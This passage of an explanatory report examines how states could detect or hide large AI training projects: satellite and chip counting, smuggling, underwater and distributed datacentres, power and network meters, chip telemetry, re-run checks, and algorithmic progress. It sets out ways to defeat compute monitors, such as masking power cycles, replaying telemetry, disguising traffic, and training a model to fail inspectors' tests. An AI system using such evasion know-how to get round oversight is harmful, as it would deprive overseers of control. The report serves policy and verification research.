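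All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. A government that wanted to hide could build the cooling plant indoors, generate its own electricity, or put the chips on the grounds of a steelworks that already has substations and cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they don't rule it out, and they are less confident that it would be difficult to hide 10,000.

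A Chinese project could be easier to hide than the size of American datacentres suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's datacentre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's compute, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealment of a site that size. Washington could be fairly sure of seeing a Chinese datacentre as large as Colossus 2, but a secret one the size of Horinger would be harder to detect.

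### Counting chips instead of buildings

A hidden cluster needs chips that someone bought from a manufacturer, so Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large one could be from the number of chips whose owners can't be traced. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million included 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million spread among smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that.

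The world's unaccounted-for chips add up to about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2, the largest known site, holds. The chip count alone is a weak limit, because it does not rule out a secret site of about that size. Such a site is very unlikely, since a government would have to collect almost all of those chips to build it, but a tenth of them would supply a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

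The count is also approximate, because Epoch AI derives it mainly from financial data. Chipmakers publish their revenue, and analysts estimate which customers it came from and what they paid per chip. Nvidia has said, for example, that about half of its datacentre revenue comes from its biggest cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total, which is spread among dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects.

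Researchers can sometimes compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number in its known datacentres. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, about 250,000 were in the datacentre Oracle built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. That is about half of the purchases, and Oracle's other cloud customers could plausibly account for the rest. If a company had bought 500,000 and researchers could find only 50,000, they would have good reason to ask where the others were.

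The method can produce large errors. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the institute discovered in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire estimate of unaccounted chips. It also suggests that the 20.2 million "chips" in their calculation are H100-equivalents, since 5% of 20 million is one million, and that the number of physical chips would be different.

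### Smuggled chips

American export controls give smugglers a reason to hide the chip purchases that American analysts most want to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. The upper end is more than the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten thought might be unaccounted for worldwide.

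Indictments and investigative reporting support nearly 300,000 of these, and Epoch AI estimated the rest. In one case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Another allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, whose datacentres reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025).

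Chinese companies buy smuggled chips because they want the same hardware as their American competitors, and many probably run them in commercial buildings that satellites have photographed. Smuggling makes the American estimate of Chinese compute less reliable, but it doesn't show that Beijing is hiding a project. If Beijing wanted to hide one, it could use the existing supply routes.

Nvidia's accounts don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, without saying which companies own them.

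Hiding a fixed stock of chips becomes less useful over time. Since August 2024 the record for compute in one datacentre has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a secret cluster that equalled the largest site today would have a quarter of the record-holder's compute 14 months later. To keep up, the owner would have to keep buying chips, and any purchase might alert someone. A fall in the compute the project needs could offset this disadvantage.

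### Electricity records and people

A datacentre that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual pattern of electricity use. A cluster in training draws power steadily, while shops and offices use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten think a utility would notice a 10 MW load but could not tell from its size alone that it came from AI. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some drawing up to 500 MW.

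A 2023 survey estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 MW, probably an undercount because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. That is few enough for a large intelligence service to examine one by one. For datacentres above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, which includes only buildings labelled as datacentres. Millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States have electricity bills similar to that of a 0.1 MW site.

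The electricity records belong to the utility. Under an agreement, a government could let inspectors see them. A rival hiding a superintelligence project would not, so the state that declared the red line would have to steal them. The rival could also avoid leaving such records by generating power on site, though its fuel deliveries or gas pipeline might then attract attention.

People may be the best source on a site that satellites have missed. Engineers have to install and repair the chips, suppliers have to deliver them, and researchers have to use them. Any of them could talk to a journalist, a foreign agent or a relative. Photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar in Syria showed American analysts that it was a nuclear reactor, which years of satellite images had not. But a site with 100 H100-equivalents needs few workers, and a government can draw them from its own security services.

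Underground sites are harder to spot from above once the digging is finished. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, or electromagnetic noise from the equipment. The sensors have to be close, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to check a suspected site rather than to search for one. Dampers on the machinery could weaken the vibrations.

### Datacentres under the sea

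*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether data centers could be hidden on the seabed. Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, now runs commercial underwater data centers off Hainan. Seawater cools the servers, so the site needs no cooling towers. Fewer than 1% of Microsoft's servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land.

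The capsule used 240 kW and had no AI chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents might fill 75 to 100 capsules and would need over 600 times as much power, which Teague and colleagues think undersea cables could supply. Repairs would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs need a technician to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. The operator of an underwater cluster would instead have to install many spares and keep routing around failures.

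Satellites would probably not notice the heat. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the sea has to flow past a 200 MW cluster to keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation. They assume a cluster 100 metres across whose heat mixes through ten metres of water, and seawater that takes about 4 million joules to warm each cubic metre by one degree:

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

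Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake, the same method gives roughly 0.7 to 2.4°C of warming for a 150 MW cluster, which a satellite might detect. An operator trying to hide a cluster would therefore avoid sheltered water.

Listening works a little better. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a microphone in the water could detect the cluster from about 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so the listener would usually have to trespass. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so analysts would need sonar images to confirm the source.

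An underwater datacentre would be easiest to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required, and they normally broadcast their positions. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and so have shipyards that can make large pressure hulls. Repair ships would also return to the site throughout a long training run. Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a datacentre underwater is possible but less likely than hiding one in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where engineers can walk up to a broken machine.

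Hiding the hardware in an existing factory would avoid most of the delay that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from building underground. Teague and colleagues point out that the equipment could arrive in normal shipments and the staff would come and go like any other workers. A factory is the cheapest hiding place and the least conspicuous to set up, though it is probably easier to find once it is running.

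### Why developers train in one place

A rival could also avoid building anything large, but this has been difficult because of how chips share the work of training.

A model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how every parameter should change to make the model's predictions slightly better. This list of changes, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter. All the groups then average their gradients, update their copies in the same way, and start on the next batch. Without the averaging, the copies would become separate models.

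Large models add another problem because one copy does not fit on one chip. Each chip in a group holds part of the model, and the chips exchange intermediate results many times in every step. Inside a datacentre they do this over short, very fast cables. Outsiders cannot intercept the traffic because it never leaves the building.

Suppose two sites want to train a model with a trillion parameters, each has a full copy, and a training step takes ten seconds. If every entry in the gradient takes two bytes, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step. That requires a connection of 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. On a 10-gigabit line, which a company can rent in most cities, one exchange would take almost 27 minutes, and the chips would be busy less than 1% of the time.

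Large companies can get around this with better cables. A single pair of modern optical fibres can carry several terabits a second. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several datacentres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. These companies have fast private networks and large sites, and they were not trying to hide. But a government that controls its country's telephone companies could also obtain fibre, and could then split a project between a few medium-sized sites without any new training method.

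### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a training method that needs much less bandwidth.

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting point.
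4. The sites exchange these differences and average them, then apply the result to the original copy.
5. Everyone begins again from the new shared model.

In the original experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged updates once every 500 steps and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. The largest model had 400 million parameters, which is tiny compared with frontier models.

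In the example with two sites, an exchange every 500 steps means one every 83 minutes. Average traffic falls from 1.6 terabits a second to 3.2 gigabits a second, which fits on the rented line. Each exchange still takes 27 minutes, so the chips lose about a quarter of their working time if they wait for it to finish. Compressing each number from sixteen bits to four cuts the wait to less than seven minutes and the loss to about 7%. The sites could also keep training while the data travel and apply the update slightly late.

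Prime Intellect, an American company, used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on three continents. The chips were busy 83% to 96% of the time, depending on how far apart the machines were. These figures count only the time lost to waiting. Copies that train separately for longer may also learn less from the same amount of computing, and this shortfall tends to grow with the number of sites. Nobody has published a test with the hundred thousand chips that Teague and colleagues take as the size of a frontier run.

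The largest run over ordinary internet connections that its developers knew of in March 2026 was Covenant-72B. Volunteers who could join and leave as they liked trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A larger run may have followed. A common rule estimates the operations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

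6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

This is about an eighth of what Scher and colleagues think DeepSeek used for R1, and about half the 10^24 operations at which their draft treaty would ban a training run. It is still far below the frontier, since Colossus 2 could do the same computation in under 15 minutes if its chips achieved half their rated speed.

### How small the scattered sites could be

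DiLoCo requires each site to hold a full copy of the model and the other values used in training, which together take roughly 12 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need about 12 terabytes at each site, or at least 150 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Engineers could spread one copy over several sites, but those sites would again have to exchange data constantly.

A site with 150 H100s uses about as much electricity as a few supermarkets, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, satellites would have almost nothing to detect. The minimum site size for this kind of training is therefore far below what analysts can find, and a rival could build 100 sites with 1,000 H100s each, none of which would stand out on its own.

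A treaty limit on cluster size faces the same problem. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which is enough memory to train a model with about 100 billion parameters. A hundred such groups would reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days if they lost no efficiency. Their draft would still forbid the run, but inspectors would have trouble noticing it and would have to detect the project through its chip purchases, staff or network traffic.

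### What scattering gives away

A project that scatters its hardware avoids the big substation, cooling towers and cleared land that satellites detect best. It still needs the same number of chips and at least as much electricity in total. If the sites work less efficiently than one big cluster, it needs more of both, or more time.

A scattered project also has more sites to keep secret. If each site had a 5% chance of being found in a year, independently of the others, a project with one site would have a 95% chance of staying hidden for the year. With 20 sites, the chance that none is found falls to about 36%, and with 100 it is less than 1%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the sites might share a supplier or an informer. Finding one site would also reveal less. A room with 1,000 H100s could belong to a bank or a university, and analysts would have to connect it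 to the other sites before they knew they had found a superintelligence project.

The traffic between scattered sites might help investigators find them. A single secret datacentre can cut itself off from the internet, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect signals intelligence to reveal very little about it. Scattered sites have to keep exchanging data. In the two-site example, each would send 2 terabytes every 83 minutes, or about 35 terabytes a day. If the sites encrypted the data, an eavesdropper could not read it but could still see how much moved, when, and between which addresses. Bursts of the same size leaving many modest buildings every hour and a half would look strange.

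The operator could smooth out the bursts, disguise them as backups or video, or send them over government fibre that foreign spies cannot easily reach. To find such traffic, a state would also have to monitor a large part of the rival's domestic network, which is much harder than photographing its datacentres. Nobody has publicly shown that an intelligence service could identify a distributed training run this way.

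Scattering becomes easier once training is over. Copies of a finished model do not have to average anything, so they can run at different sites and send each other text and code, which use hardly any bandwidth. The 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could therefore work in many buildings with little loss, although their larger experiments would still need big clusters. A trillion-parameter model needs about 2 terabytes of memory to run, the capacity of 25 H100s, and one group of that size can serve many copies at once.

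## What a known datacentre reveals about its use

Suppose analysts have found a rival's datacentre and worked out that it holds 10,000 H100s. They still have to find out what the owner is using the chips for, and whether all of them are running.

The number of chips in a datacentre sets only an upper limit on how much computing it can do. At half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take a little over two days to pass 10^24 operations, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty bans a training run. Whether they have carried out a banned run depends on what they were computing, which an observer can't see from the building.

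### How training differs from running a model

In each training step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), the chips calculate the gradient (the backward pass), and an optimiser uses the gradient to update the parameters. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a passage of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running the forward pass alone.

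Power measurements can distinguish training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 open models, ran them, or did other work. A program trained on these recordings correctly identified training, inference and other computing 97% of the time, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power during the optimiser update.

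In a large cluster the pattern is slower and much bigger. Thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by around 30% during the exchange. For a 100 MW cluster that would mean a swing of about 30 MW. Inference has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

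Network traffic differs even more. Two sites training a trillion-parameter model together with standard methods send each other 2 terabytes at every step, whereas a model answering a customer sends a few bytes for each token.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Software scores the attempts, and the chips then adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Making the attempts is ordinary inference, and it can take most of the computation because hard tasks need long attempts.

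Suppose a developer uses four-fifths of its chips to make attempts and the rest to update the model. A meter on any chip in the larger group would correctly record that the chip was running a model, but not that it was helping to train one. The developer could also put the two groups in different buildings, but it would then have to send each updated model back to the chips making the attempts. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so sending an update every ten minutes would require about 27 gigabits a second, which an inspector watching the network link might notice.

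Gargiulo and Kulp recorded other kinds of training. Their closest case mixed small updates into long stretches of inference, and their program caught between 48% and 88% of these recordings when the disguise was new to it. A further test for the dip in power during an update raised the figure to at least 98%. The updates therefore seem to be detectable, but only if inspectors are monitoring the chips that make them.

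*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a broader doubt about using the distinction between training and inference as a legal boundary. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and methods for adapting finished models are becoming more powerful.

An intelligence recursion would be especially hard to identify from a datacentre's power use, because the work of AI agents doing research is mostly inference.

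### What outsiders can learn

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists ten ways to check on a state's AI work. Five of them need little or no permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Customs and financial records mostly help establish what hardware a site contains. Energy use and whistleblowers can reveal more about what the site is doing.

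Stolen records of a site's electricity use would at least show whether it was busy. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could also use the total energy consumed to make a rough estimate of how many operations the site had performed. If its power use rose and fell with the waking hours of nearby cities, the site would probably be serving customers there, though the owner could use the quiet hours for training.

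Ordinary electricity records would miss the one-second cycle, because utilities often record a large customer's use only every 15 or 30 minutes. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, it caught only 32% of training runs. Cooling water warms and cools too slowly to show the cycle either. The power swings are large enough for grid operators to treat them as an engineering problem, so the rival's own grid engineers might notice a training run. A foreign service would need their instruments or their help.

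Job advertisements can show that a company is recruiting people to design reinforcement-learning tasks or automate its own research, perhaps months before it has results. But they show only what the company intends, and a government project can recruit in private. Research papers sometimes give the method and the number of chips used, but only for finished work that the company is willing to discuss.

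Released models are the best public evidence of a developer's AI capability, because foreign analysts can test them. If a released model can do a week of programming unaided, its developer has AI at least that capable. But the developer may also have a better, unreleased model, and the released one may be months old, so analysts learn little from it about what the datacentre is doing now.

Intercepted messages could help fill that gap, and might even reveal when a training run is due to end. A human source could also explain which internal test scores the researchers take seriously. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. In 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Someone who told a foreign government about a secret state project would take a far greater risk, and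 Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined government might block its staff from making contact at all.

### What inspectors add

Three of Wasil and colleagues' methods need the other state's permission: visits to datacentres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors inside a datacentre can count the chips, see how cables connect them and confirm that those declared idle are off. They cannot see what a running chip is computing, so Wasil and colleagues think they would probably need chips with activity logs to catch a forbidden training run. At the developer's offices, inspectors could interview staff, read training records and perhaps review code.

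The last two methods rely on chips that report their location or send a notice when somebody uses them for a forbidden purpose.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine such methods in more detail for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of checks and think each could eventually verify compliance largely on its own.

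| Layer | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Log traces of each chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems, and older chips may need replacing |
| Devices on network links | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check, with re-run samples, that declared work explains all the computing | Needs computers that both sides trust |
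| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying and interception | Unclear effectiveness, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that states could set up the staff-based layers with relatively little preparation, but expected that a state could get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI had similarly judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, although physical inspections could often make up for missing technology. In 2026 researchers published several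 tests of the technical layers, nearly all of them small.

### Meters on the power supply

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real AI datacentre, so they simulated one. They wrote a program that follows the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down, which happens because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. Given five minutes of power readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. It also raised a false alarm on 1% of readings from sites with no large run, which would mean about three a day at each site. They therefore combined the evidence from many readings, which produced only three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days at such sites.

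An operator can try to hide training by making the steps irregular. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid 73% of the five-minute readings, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Batteries between the chips and the meter might be a cheaper way to hide the cycle. Inspectors would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the batteries.

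An alarm from this kind of meter means that something at the site has a regular cycle. That cycle could come from bulk document processing or from a small training run that the agreement allowed.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a program that learns what the owner's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it doesn't need to recognise training. On one H200 with a very small model, it detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

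The method depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the program completely missed the best-hidden training run and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, then occasionally test the alarm with training they had started themselves.

Kimpson also tried two programs that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, both developed on the same type of chip. One detected the hidden training but also classed every instance of a model reading a customer's prompt as training. The other made few mistakes with prompts but missed the best-hidden run. These results are a reason to doubt that a program that scores 97% on its developers' recordings would do as well in a foreign datacentre.

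### How much hidden work a meter can exclude

Inspectors also need to know how much computing the owner did beyond the declared work. A power meter is a poor way to measure this because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending partly on the numbers the chip was multiplying.

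Suppose the owner declares work that takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The inspectors cannot tell how much energy each operation really used, so they have to accept a total based on 2.19 picojoules. The owner arranges for the work to use 1.10 and saves 143 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's background power use frees another 41 watts. Hidden work in a simpler number format can use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, so the spare power allows:

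(143 + 41) watts ÷ 0.51 picojoules ≈ 361 trillion operations a second

In the worst case, hidden work could fill the unused 58% of the time and reach 1.16 times the chip's rated speed for the declared work, because its simpler format runs twice as fast. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors could do much better by re-running the declared work on their own chips, which would lower the limit to about 6% of capacity, but only if several other conditions held. One is that they would have to know the clock speed the owner had set for the chip, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of checking this is ready for use.

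Even 6% could matter at a large site. In a datacentre with 100,000 H100s, it would equal 6,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about four days at half speed. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested A100s and did not extend their result to whole datacentres.

### Devices on network links

A device on the cables between chips could record the traffic and check whether the declared work would explain it. Baker and colleagues still listed this analysis as an open research problem in 2025.

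Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. Inspectors would leave fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but allow only a slow link to the outside. If such a group generated 100,000 tokens a second for customers, at four bytes per token, it would need about 3 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would not affect the service. Sending a 2-terabyte gradient over the same link would take more than 18 days, so even a distributed training method that exchanged updates only once every few hundred steps would be far too slow. The limit would also obstruct reinforcement learning split between buildings, because the updated model would have to travel over the slow link.

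Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would not stop training inside a group. At half speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about six months.

### Checks built into chips

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings once a second from nine types of chip during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Their program identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. The hardest disguises came from an opponent who knew how an earlier version of the program worked. The program detected 43% to 87% of these cases when it had not seen that disguise before. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised cases when training was spread across several chips.

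These readings are cheap to collect and do not expose the owner's models or data, but they pass through software that the owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the owner cannot alter them. That would require protected readings, signed transmissions and monitoring software that nobody could replace. Without these, an owner could train a model while playing back readings from an ordinary day of serving customers.

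Scher and Thiergart hoped to add the protection by placing a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, for comparison with the declared work, and would destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. They thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the wider design, FlexHEG, as still at an early stage.

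### Re-running declared work

The most direct test of a declaration is to do some of the work again. For a training run, it might go like this:

1. The owner records the code, the data and the model's parameters at regular intervals during the run.
2. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random.
3. A computer that both governments trust starts from the parameters at the beginning of each interval and repeats the training.
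4. Inspectors compare the result with the parameters the owner saved at the end. They have to allow small differences, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.
5. They add up the chip-hours that the declared work needed and compare the total with the chip-hours available.

Random sampling lets inspectors check only some of the intervals. If 5% of the intervals were false, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might design code and data to pass such partial checks, and list tests for this among the unsolved problems.

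The last step is also demanding. A datacentre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 would still be enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 operations at half speed, which would exceed the draft treaty's limit.

Both governments would also have to trust the computer used for the re-runs, since it would handle the owner's code and data. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve.

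### How capable the model is

Even if all these checks work, inspectors could confirm that a rival trained two models with 8 × 10^23 operations each, just under the limit, and still miss an important difference between them. One may be a customer-service chatbot and the other much better at AI research, because its developers had a better method or better training tasks. The power readings, network records and re-run samples could be almost identical for both. Baker and colleagues make the general point that confirming a model's compute or test score doesn't establish whether the rule has dealt with the danger.

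Inspectors could ask to test the models. They would need to be sure that they had the right model, that neither side could steal anything during the test, and that the test measured what mattered. Scher and Thiergart think some chips can help with the first two by running only code that both sides have approved, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. They also think the science of testing models is so young that inspectors might be unable to verify many important properties even with perfect security.

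The owner would also benefit from a poor result. It could train the model to fail certain questions, or withhold the software that lets it work on long tasks. Researchers who use the model every day might give inspectors a better idea of its ability than a test would, if they were honest. But even they might not know whether it could run a research project on its own until they let it try.

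## Algorithmic progress and the length of the warning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a datacentre that is too small for a superintelligence bid this year may be large enough in two years, even if its owner adds no chips. A rival's project may therefore be easier to hide because it needs less hardware, and it may also advance faster, leaving other governments less time to stop it.

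### How quickly the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

A later study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind arrived at about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first used scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing the models showed what extra compute achieved by itself. Multiplying the compute by e,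 about 2.7, added 0.168 points of ability. Better methods added about 0.297 points a year to the leading models with no extra compute. The yearly saving is therefore:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 averages three quite different figures. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold saving each year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold saving. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI asked how quickly other developers can match a model once somebody has trained it. For each of a series of ability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had set a new record for the least training compute and fitted a line through the records. The yearly reduction in training compute ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold across levels, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave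 more weight to the levels he trusted was nearly 60-fold. His own forecast was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the two earlier studies, now guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

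### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason through problems or use tools. Much of the recent improvement has come from that stage. The higher figures include some of these gains, but developers publish so little about post-training that nobody has measured them well.

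The higher figures also describe developers who are following a leader. They can train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho's article cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to distill.

The first superintelligence bid would aim at abilities that no model has, so Scher's range of 16 to 60 probably overstates how fast its hardware needs will fall. The range is more relevant to later attempts by a second country or a small company to repeat the result.

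The data are also poor, because developers often keep their training compute secret and some tune their models to score well on popular benchmarks. A reader of Scher's post objected to the tuning, and also noted that reasoning models reduce training compute by using more compute each time they are run. Scher accepted that tuning was a real limitation. The reader still forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year, not far from Scher's twentyfold.

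A more sceptical blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes that training efficiency has been improving exponentially at these rates. It points to nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and costs 600 times less to train. The cost fell roughly 2.5-fold a year over about seven years, partly because hardware got cheaper.

An average rate of algorithmic progress can also hide large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. An analyst who knew a rival project's exact chip count could still badly misjudge the model it could train. But the study attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods that developers share improved efficiency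 only 7.5-fold.

### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

If a superintelligence project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, 10,000 would be enough in log 10 ÷ log r years, where r is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The table also shows the time until 1,000 would be enough.

| Yearly saving | Years until 10,000 are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
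| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The smallest site that analysts can usually find by satellite has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. On the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a government that drew its red line at large datacentres would have about two years before a bid for superintelligence could fit inside a datacentre that its analysts might miss. On the highest estimate, it would have less than seven months. Building a new datacentre often takes longer than seven months, and negotiating most treaties would too.

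The starting figure is invented, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. The table also assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. The shift to transformers accounts for about 72% of the measured gains, so much of the apparent progress may come from one old idea that works better as developers add chips.

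An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the extreme version of this as a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. A discovery that raises A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the developer lacks the compute to use it. If AI progress worked like this, a rival that kept its project small to avoid detection would also keep its model weak.

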